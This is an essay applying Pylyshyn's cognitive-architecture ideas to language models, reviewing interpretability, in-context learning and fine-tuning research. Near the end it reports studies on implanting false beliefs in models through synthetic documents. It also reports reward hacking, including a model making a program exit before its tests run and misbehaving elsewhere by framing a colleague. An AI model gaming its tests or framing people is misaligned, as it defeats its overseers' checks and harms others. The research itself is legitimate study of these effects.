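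The emulated machine best explains why the model wrote "carry the 1" at a certain point, or why longer numbers took more steps. It is a poor candidate for the architecture of the model as a whole, because a different prompt can produce a different machine, just as a person with a pencil can follow different programs. An emulated machine is also only as reliable as the model that runs it. If the model misreads a digit, the rules of addition can't explain the mistake, and we have to examine the circuits or the weights.

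### How many explanations fit one network?

A circuit is a serious candidate only if researchers can establish what it computes, and predicting behaviour isn't enough to establish that. For example, the model Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychological experiments. Its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested other language models on one of the tasks. These models had no special training for the task and received only information about how it worked, but they matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A close match therefore doesn't show which basic operations produced the choices.

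Anderson argued that we can't use behaviour to decide between rival models. That argument doesn't apply directly to a network, because we can record and change every number in it, but a similar problem arises for the recordings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, the relation between the two switches and the hall lamp. The network had two middle layers of three units each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They used both main strategies for explaining a network.

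The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers removed every possible combination of units and connections and tested what was left. They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers by themselves. They then looked for ways of reading each remaining unit as a logic gate, such as "both" or "at least one", that fit its activity. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

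The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. Researchers test a match by swapping values between runs. Suppose we run network A with only the first switch up, and the lamp is on. We then run it with both switches up and record that the "both" unit is 1. We repeat the first run but force the "both" unit to be 1. The output unit now receives 1 − 1 = 0, and the lamp goes off, as it should if the network follows the rule "at least one, but not both" and that unit holds the variable "both". The proportion of swaps that give the predicted result is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

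Méloux and colleagues tried to match two different algorithms to the units of their network. They found 159 ways to do so with perfect accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

As the researchers widened the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second. The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

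For Pylyshyn's purposes, these totals exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but strong equivalence requires the same method, regardless of where a system carries it out. A network with a spare copy of a circuit still uses one method. A circuit that works when the rest of the network is removed is sufficient for the task, but the complete network may not rely on it. Exclusive-or also has only four combinations of inputs, so an algorithm has few chances to fail. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss because the methods themselves differ.

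When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical relations at once, they found fewer explanations for each relation as they added more, up to about four, and no clear change after that. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which might restrict the possible explanations much further, but it also has far more units in which to find them. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that someone would have to show why.

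They also ask whether a single explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that works. But Pylyshyn wanted to know which method a system uses, so someone looking for its architecture can't accept two methods as equally good answers.

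### When the mapping does the work

A unit in a large network rarely stands for just one thing. To find a variable spread over many units, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates the numbers in a layer into new ones. They swap some of the new numbers between runs, translate the result back and let the network continue. The map is usually linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

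Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen without this restriction. They proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
3. At every layer, some set of values would produce each possible output.
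4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Because the layer still contains the whole input, the map can compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and set the layer's activations to values that make the network give that answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the map is doing the computation. Pylyshyn put limits on transducers to stop theorists from hiding reasoning in them in a similar way.

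The fifth assumption turned out to be unnecessary in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, the most flexible map gave almost perfect results at every stage of training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

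A second task, on a smaller network, showed the effect of flexibility in the maps. The network had to classify whether two pairs of items were both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, as opposed to one of each. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, which seemed to show where the computation happened. Flexible maps removed this difference, and they still achieved over 80 percent on an untrained network.

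One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model, the results with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something real. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Other research suggests that networks store some information in ways that linear maps would miss.

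The layer operations do give a reason to prefer simple maps, though. The next layer reads its input through weighted sums, so it can immediately use any variable that a weighted sum can pick out. If extracting a variable takes a separate eight-layer network, the model may not be able to do so in its remaining layers. This suggests that a map should compute no more than the part of the network it is supposed to describe.

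Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work with any names, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names. Testing on ordinary sentences left out of the training set is not strict enough, because the maps did well on such sentences in the main experiments. The new inputs have to differ from the training sentences in a way that is irrelevant to the proposed algorithm.

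Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose we add a unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no connections to anything after it. The model behaves exactly as before. We then choose a linear map in which one of the new numbers combines this unit with the part of the layer that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping this number between sentences both carries over the gender information and changes the verb. The model then seems to have a rule that a man "is" and a woman "are", although it has no such rule.

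The researchers call this a *parasite feature*, and they found examples in real models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps they used were only slightly more flexible than the usual ones. They conclude that a proposed variable has to pass the swapping test, but that passing isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

In the thought experiment, a different test, deleting the idle unit, would expose the mistake. The model would go on writing exactly what it wrote before, so the unit can't be part of how it chooses verbs. Real models are harder to test, since information about gender may be mixed up with information the model uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates two questions that the swapping test can confuse. One is whether a network and an algorithm respond alike when someone interferes with them, and the other is where in the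 network each variable is. To answer the second, a researcher has to assign each variable a separate part of the network.

A description can also match a network perfectly and be uninformative because it is as complex as the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself. A list of all the weights can't be wrong, but it doesn't show what any of the states represent. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the network without moving the complexity into the map between them.

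Researchers can use compiled networks to check the methods themselves. For example, they can take a network that Tracr has built to sort numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, and test whether a method also finds a perfect match for bucket sort. If it does, the method's result on a trained network is weak evidence. Lindner and colleagues regard such checks as a minimum standard, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model.

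## Telling a language model something: what its context can and cannot change

Researchers can test whether a network's behaviour changes sensibly when it receives new information, even if they disagree about what its circuits compute. Pylyshyn's penetrability test, in which an experimenter changes what people believe and checks whether a function changes to match, is easier to run on a language model than on a person. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question thousands of times with different information in its context each time, whereas a person who has heard that an imagined box is full of lead can't go back to not having heard it.

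### A penetrability test for language models

Suppose we want to know whether news can change how a model gets from one day of the week to the next. We could proceed like this:

1. Measure the function. The model answers that Wednesday follows Tuesday, and so on for the other days.
2. Put some news in the context that makes a particular change reasonable. If a village has abolished Wednesdays, Thursday should follow Tuesday there, but Saturday should still follow Friday.
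3. Keep the content and change the wording. The news could be in French, or in a calendar with six columns, or in a remark that the villagers go to bed on Tuesday and wake up on Thursday.
4. Keep most of the wording and change the content. "The village has abolished its Wednesday market" is no reason to skip a day.
5. Add news that removes the reason. If the villagers brought Wednesday back last year, the original answers should return.

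The French sentence and the calendar share hardly any tokens, so if both have the same effect, the effect depends on what they mean. We should also ask about consequences the news doesn't mention, such as which day comes two days after Monday. A model that skips Wednesday in one question but not in the other may only have a switch for the first question, like the night-setting button on a camera. If no answer changes, we should check whether the model can report that the village has no Wednesdays. Otherwise we would make the mistake of the experimenter who gives up on the Monty Hall puzzle after ten minutes.

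Layout can also change a model's answers. Suppose the model makes more mistakes when the question is in capital letters. The capitals caused the mistakes, but this is not penetration, because they contain no information about the week that would make the new answers reasonable. But layout sometimes carries content, since capitals can mark emphasis and indentation can mark a quotation. To check, we can return to the plain layout and state in words what the capitals might have meant. If the answers still change, the model was probably responding to the content.

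Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, though *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) refers to their beliefs. The test requires only that a model's behaviour change with the content of its context.

### Swapped labels and rearranged words

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) changed what labels meant. In one of their seven tasks, a model reads short texts, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then labels a new one. The researchers swapped the labels in the examples, so that every favourable text was labelled "negative". They still scored the new answers by the labels' ordinary meanings, so a model that adopts the swap scores below 50 percent.

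The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. These tasks had only two labels, so the model followed the swapped meanings about 77 percent of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers.

When the labels were "foo" and "bar", which had no earlier meaning to override, large models did nearly as well as with ordinary labels. Fine-tuning on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning these labels but worse at following swapped ones. Accuracy was scored against the usual labels, so a model that followed the swap scored below chance. The original models' accuracy fell as low as 31 percent, while the fine-tuned versions never scored below chance. Fine-tuning seems to have improved their ability to learn labels from examples, but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings even more.

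Later tests on small models had similar results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave swapped examples to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Across eight tasks, the models never correctly applied the swapped meanings. He concludes that examples mostly adjust how a text is matched to meanings the model already has.

Larger models with the same kinds of layers can swap the meanings of the labels, so these failures must depend on size and training. They therefore don't show that the meanings are part of the architecture, at least if the architecture is the layer operations. The examples are also ambiguous, because a reader who sees 32 wrongly labelled texts might conclude either that "positive" now means negative or that whoever labelled them made mistakes. A fairer test would state the swap in a sentence, in several wordings, and then withdraw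 it.

The context can also change a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. A program took a random walk between neighbouring words and listed the words it passed. The researchers then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

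The researchers averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a long enough list, the plot looked like the grid. In another test the words were on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite by layer 26.

Park and colleagues measured how well the activations fit a layout by adding up the squared distances between neighbours. Suppose the layout is a line from "apple" to "car" to "bird". If the activations put them at 0, 1 and 2, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If "car" and "bird" swap places, it is 4 + 1 = 5. In the experiments, this total reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers also calculated how accuracy would rise if the model did the task by copying words that had appeared next to the current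 one, and the real curve was different.

The days of the week gave a mixed result. The researchers put the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order, and with enough context the model followed the new order. But the two directions in which the activations varied most still showed the ordinary week, and the next two showed the shuffled week. Similarly, someone who has practised the alphabet may still think of Q first after hearing that a letter is missing, but then work out the right answer.

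The grid may not be a case of penetration, even though the activations came to match what one could infer about the words from the list. The list contains no description of the layout. Neighbouring words appear next to each other in it, so attention could make their activations more alike through a fixed averaging operation, without any inference. We could find out by describing the layout instead ("the apple is directly above the bird") and checking whether the same grid appears.

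### Changing activations on instruction

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can change its activations in response to an instruction. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, they adapted neurofeedback, the kind of biofeedback that uses brain activity. They calculated a weighted sum of the activations in one layer for sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, then gave sentences with a high sum one label and those with a low sum another. After showing a model up to 256 labelled sentences, they told it to imitate one of the labels.

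In the first version of the task, the model wrote its own sentence, and the sum moved strongly in the requested direction. But a model can do this by writing about a different sort of behaviour, since its later passes take the words it has written as input. The request then affects the sum through the text, much as a belief about where your keys are affects what you see by making you look at the table.

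In the second version, the researchers supplied the sentence. The words were the same whichever label the model had to imitate, so any difference had to come from the earlier context. The models still shifted the sum, but much less. They had the most success with a sum that separated moral from immoral sentences, and less with sums that had no clear meaning and varied little between sentences. The effect was stronger in larger models and later layers, and close to zero in early layers.

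A transformer's design may explain part of this last result. If a model needs ten layers to work out what an instruction means, its first nine layers can't use that meaning while they process the next sentence. The design itself, rather than anything the model has learned, would then shield early layers from the meaning of the context, though not from its individual words.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence. The models' activations represented the word more strongly than when the models were told not to think about it. But even telling them not to think about the word strengthened its representation compared with giving no instruction.

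The experiment therefore shows two kinds of effect. Both "think about it" and "don't think about it" mention the word, so the difference between their effects follows the content of the instructions. The increase after "don't think about it" is the opposite of following the instruction, so it is a causal effect of mentioning the word and not penetration.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) made a similar comparison in a model that also accepts images. While the model produced a fixed sentence about a photo, its activations matched another concept more closely when it had been told to imagine that concept than when it had been told not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61, this was true of 95 to 99 percent of the concepts. For unrelated concepts the proportion was 35 to 59 percent, so the instruction did not simply push all the activations the same way.

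None of this shows that a basic operation has changed. Activations are the values that the operations work on, and they can change while the operations stay the same, just as the numbers in a calculator's registers change when someone presses different keys.

### The division into tokens

At least one stage works the same way whatever the context contains. Before the model's first layer receives a text, a separate program called a *tokeniser* divides it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Most tokenisers use a list of tokens built in advance by *byte-pair encoding*. This method starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often, so that "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the".

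Companies use different token lists, so the same word can be divided differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini and Grok. Common letter sequences get longer tokens. In the test material of *SyntaxBench* (2026), a token covered an average of 3.2 characters of English but 1.9 characters of random text.

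A tokeniser meets Pylyshyn's conditions for a transducer better than the eye does. We can describe its input without mentioning meaning, and the same characters always produce the same tokens. If a user writes "From now on, read every letter separately", the next word still becomes the same tokens. Typing the word with a space after each letter changes the tokens, but only because it changes the input. A tokeniser fails to be a transducer only in that it starts from characters, which are already symbols, and not from physical events.

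The model receives a number in place of each token's letters, so it has to learn during training which letters the token contains, which is not easy. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) excluded models with about 3 billion parameters from its experiments because they could not spell single tokens accurately enough.

Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes counting them as something models could not do "until recently". A model that now succeeds may have learned the answer to a famous question, or it may write the word out letter by letter and count the separate tokens. Neither explanation requires the question to affect the tokeniser. Counting letters is therefore a penetrable process whose first stage, tokenisation, is impenetrable.

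The mistakes were never good evidence about the tokeniser. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how often a letter occurred in the word than on how the tokeniser had divided the word, so counting caused much of the difficulty. A model also doesn't necessarily work with letters when it gets them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models fed one character at a time rebuilt representations of whole words and relied on those. We know that the tokeniser is impenetrable because we can look up how it works, and it would be very hard to infer this from wrong answers.

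### Answering with the usual number

Models that accept images make another kind of counting mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things to produce, for example, a chicken with three legs, a puma with five and an Adidas shoe with four stripes. They asked five models to count the legs or stripes, using two neutral wordings for each question. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly.

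The models were right 17 percent of the time on average on the altered pictures and a set of optical illusions and patterned grids. About 76 percent of their answers were what one would expect without looking closely, such as saying that a puma had four legs. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, scored 31 percent. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. People who know the circles are equal still see a difference, so their knowledge does not change what they see. Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the two circles really were different sizes. For illusions of this kind, OpenAI's o3 gave the right answer for 92 percent of the original drawings and 9 percent of the modified ones. It usually gave the textbook answer, whether or not that answer matched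 the drawing. In o3, unlike in people, the well-known answer seems to have replaced whatever the picture showed.

This could happen because the model doesn't detect the extra leg, or because it detects the leg and answers "four" anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, in which a *vision encoder* turns the picture into numbers for a language model. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the encoder's output. The probe was right 95 percent of the time. The full model was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for more than 99 percent of the five-legged animals.

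So the encoder's output contained the information, and the failure came later. Under Pylyshyn's division of vision into stages, this is an effect on identifying or reporting what is there, like reading a broken B as a 13, rather than on early vision. A probe on the language model's last layer was still right 89 percent of the time.

The probe's result doesn't show whether the language model could use the information. Millière and Buckner compare such results to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. A control in the probing study supports this caution. When the pictures showed four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number, the probe was almost perfect but the complete model was right only 66 percent of the time. This model is therefore bad at counting as well as biased, and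 it may differ from the larger commercial models, whose internals the researchers could not examine.

The researchers changed the context for those models, as the penetrability test requires. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised the average score by just 1.9 points. A stronger attempt on the animal pictures had more effect. The researchers showed two models an ordinary four-legged animal and a five-legged one, said they had verified both labels, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

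| Model and context | Correct number | Usual number | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, question only | 9.5% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1, with examples and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini, question only | 0.2% | 97.2% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, with examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 78.7% |

With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number of legs, but it rarely gave the right number instead. It could not count the legs in these pictures reliably, at least without tools for enlarging them, and its bias had hidden this problem.

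Guessing could explain GPT-4.1's apparent success. About three-quarters of the altered animals were mammals with five legs, and one of the examples also had five legs. A model that ignored the picture and answered "five" whenever it received the hint would have scored about 75 percent. To check for this, we could give the same hint with a picture of an ordinary puma. A model that counts the legs should still answer "four", while one that relies on the hint should answer "five". Both would pass the test for penetrability because they respond to the content of the context, but only the first would be reporting what the picture shows.

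### Context as a change of weights

The weights stayed the same in all these experiments. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context's effect on a layer is mathematically the same as the effect of changing the layer's weights. This might seem to remove the difference between telling a model something and retraining it.

Let A be the list of numbers that the small network of ordinary units in a layer would receive without the context, d the shift that attention adds because of the context, and W the table of weights that the small network uses for its weighted sums. With the context, the weighted sums are W(A + d). Dherin and colleagues' result, in its simplest form, is that

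W(A + d) = (W + (Wd)Aᵀ/|A|²)A

Here Aᵀ is the list A written as a row, and |A|² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. The left side applies the original weights to the shifted input, and the right side applies new weights to the original input. The two sides are equal because AᵀA = |A|², so multiplying A by the added weights gives Wd, which is what the context contributed.

For example, let W double the first number and leave the second alone, so its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Let A be (1, 1) and d be (1, 0). With the context, the input is (2, 1) and the output is (4, 1). To get the same output without the context, we change the weights. Wd is (2, 0) and |A|² is 2, so the formula adds a table with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) to W. The new weights have rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). Applied to (1, 1), they give (3 + 1, 0 + 1), which is again (4, 1).

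If d stays the same but A is (1, 0), the context should turn the output into (4, 0). |A|² is then 1, and the formula adds a table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). The weight change from the first input would give (3, 0), which is wrong.

The formula always picks the smallest change that works for one input, but no larger change would work for all three. The second change also works for (1, 1), but it adds nothing for (0, 1), where the context should still add (2, 0) to the output. No table of weights can add (2, 0) for all three inputs, because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A table that added (2, 0) for each of those would have to add (4, 0) for (1, 1).

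Networks usually add a constant to each weighted sum, and in this example a lasting increase of 2 in the first constant would reproduce the context's effect for every input. This works only because we kept d the same. In a real transformer, attention draws different information from the context for different tokens, so d changes too. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, a single fixed weight change can't in general represent a context exactly.

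For a narrow task, a lasting change to a model can still do nearly the same job as a context. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to work out linear functions from examples, then looked for the single change that best fitted a sample of inputs. As the sample grew from 1 input to 100, the change also became accurate for inputs outside the sample.

But doing the same job is only weak equivalence. The researchers stress that the weight change is "implicit", meaning the hardware never computes it. The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training, so it can't explain why trained models learn from what they read. Saying that a prompt "updates the weights" would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the Re-description Fallacy, the mistake of treating a new description of a network as an explanation of what causes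 its behaviour.

In one experiment that goes beyond the algebra, Dherin and colleagues gave a transformer examples of a linear function in its context, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. The implicit weight changes from the context and the real ones from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions and reduced the error in similar ways. So on at least one simple task, giving a model examples in its context has similar effects to training it on them, though no one has shown this for news about a village's calendar.

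The identity describes a separate change to the weights for each token that the model processes, but none of these changes takes place. It therefore does not support the claim that every prompt gives a model a new architecture, even if we count the weights as part of the architecture. If we delete the news about the village from the context, the model should again answer that Wednesday follows Tuesday, without anyone restoring its weights.

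## Retraining a language model: new knowledge or new operations

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on hundreds of articles about the village that abolished Wednesdays. The news is now in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so nobody can remove it by deleting text from the context. We need another way to tell whether the model has gained new knowledge or new operations.

Pylyshyn's account suggests measuring how many conclusions change, since a single new belief can reasonably change many. A villager who learns that there are no more Wednesdays can work out that weeks are shorter, that people on a daily wage will earn less per week and that Wednesday's bin collection has to move, whereas someone who has only practised saying "Thursday" after "Tuesday" has changed one answer.

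Wide effects alone don't show that retraining gave a model new knowledge. The effects also have to be connected by inference. Damage to the component that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 6 and 9 would probably disturb both its sums and the years it gives for journal volumes, but no premise would make those mistakes reasonable.

### Facts that work in one direction

One of the simplest consequences of a fact is the same fact stated the other way round. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and the training text repeated each of these in 30 wordings that kept this order. The largest model named the right person 96.7 percent of the time when a question gave the description, but it gave the right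 description only 0.1 percent of the time when a question gave the name.

For facts that began with the name, the researchers also checked the probabilities behind the answers. Given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The result was the same with other models and a larger training set. Yet models could easily reverse such a sentence when it was in their context.

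By Pylyshyn's measure, the fine-tuned sentence looks more like a drilled response than a belief. But the test may partly measure recall. Most people can say at once which letter follows P but need longer to say which one comes before it, though they know the alphabet. They can find out by reciting a few letters, while the model had no equally easy way to search its weights.

The failure also depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps in a text. On one set of reversed questions, Llama scored 0 percent and GLM about 80 percent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

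### The same information by two routes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes more carefully. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then tested what the model could infer from it.

In Berglund and colleagues' test with celebrities, the model almost always picked the right name for a description when the facts were in its context, and almost never when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. Guessing among the four names would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favored names that had come after descriptions in its training. Its score of nearly zero therefore reflects this learned preference as well as a failure to infer the name from the description.

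In other tasks the gap was smaller:

- **Comparisons.** The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context had a noticeable but weaker advantage.
- **Syllogisms.** The model learned 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to judge what followed. Fine-tuning gave results above chance, and context gave much better ones.
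- **A hierarchy of categories.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short documents about them. Context was moderately better overall, although the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in it. Neither route worked well for categories about which the documents stated a single fact.

In the hierarchy, the fine-tuned model did better than chance even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts may have helped. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could connect eagles with birds by association, without reversing the first sentence.

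They also tested a procedure, an invented set of rules for rewriting mathematical expressions. Context again did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, and fine-tuning improved steadily with more. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of rules as on familiar ones. These results are preliminary, and the score measured the overlap between the model's text and the correct answer. But they suggest that the advantage of context isn't confined to facts, so it can't be used to tell facts from skills.

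Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model write out what followed from the documents, then added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuned models then often did better than models with the documents in context. This complicates Pylyshyn's measure, because a fine-tuned model that reaches the right conclusions may have inferred them from a new premise, or it may have been trained on them.

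### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs through training. For one false fact, that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where it was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They tested 24 false facts this way and compared the results with those from the most convincing prompts they could produce.

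Tasks that depended on a false fact without mentioning it tested how far the fact had spread. One task was to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both fine-tuned and prompted models generally reasoned from the false fact. A model that had learned a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

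This resembles the effects of a belief much more closely than the one-way facts about celebrities did. But the researchers started from a detailed description of each imaginary world, including some of its implications, so the documents may have stated some of the conclusions outright. They also found that variety in the documents contributed a lot to the spread.

Fine-tuning and prompting differed most when someone challenged the model. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue with it for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their false beliefs unless these were absurd, while the prompted models often gave them up.

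Slocum and colleagues treat this resistance as a sign of genuine belief. On Pylyshyn's test it is weaker evidence, because a belief should respond to good evidence, and the Müller-Lyer illusion also survives argument. Resistance can be reasonable too, since someone who had read 40,000 documents in favour of hot ovens would have reason to doubt one critic. The inconsistencies are more revealing. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A premise available to all of the model's reasoning should have affected both tasks.

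In smaller models, too, false claims learned in training spread unevenly to related claims. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses a probe to score, from 0 to 1, how true a Llama model represents a statement to be. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on false baking instructions raised its score for the false claim from 0.09 to 0.47, but related claims barely changed, going from 0.47 to 0.45. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related claims rose from 0.48 to 0.75. However, the training also shifted unrelated claims that should have stayed the same, so this model's wider changes were less clearly rational.

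Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in its task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn this in training can also start to misbehave elsewhere, such as by framing a colleague in a simulated office. A training prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior.

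Jose and Stastny put the same idea into about 56,000 documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than hacking models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure of misbehaviour compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. Models trained with the prompt scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to hack.

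The claim that hacking is acceptable had the expected effect when it was in the context, and roughly the opposite effect when training on documents had put it in the weights. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. When they instead used documents to link hacking with particular ethical views, the models adopted those views after learning to hack. The implanted claim seems to have influenced later learning more by association than by inference.

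Training can also change how a model treats what it reads. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each time with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in that part and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt. The proportion rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The first figure is low partly because the original model, when it used a fact, almost always said where it had found it. The trained model was also easier to talk out of its new beliefs than models trained on a single fact.

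Since the new facts weren't in the training data, the training must have changed what the model does with the marked text. We could call this change a new operation for taking in facts, or a learned belief that anything in that part of the prompt is true. To tell which it is, we could tell the model that the marked text now contains only lies. A model with the learned belief should stop relying on the text, whereas a fixed operation would still take it in as fact.

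Some changes from training involve no inference. *Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls continued lists of numbers. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists, and its favourite animal changed from the dolphin to the owl. Nobody could infer a liking for owls from the numbers, so the change is more like the effect of a drug than of being told something.

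These experiments count against the simple rule that context changes beliefs and fine-tuning changes operations. Fine-tuning on varied documents can produce something that works as a premise in many tasks, though not in others. Fine-tuning on a sentence in one fixed order produces something closer to a habit.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

We can also look for operations that stay the same through training. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. The model reads a text listing the object in each of seven boxes, such as the apple in Box F, and has to complete "Box F contains the".

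Each layer's attention consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Prakash and colleagues found a set of 72 heads in Llama-7B that was enough for the task. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model did the task as well as it did with all its heads intact. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
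|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, through all the weights | 82% | 72% |

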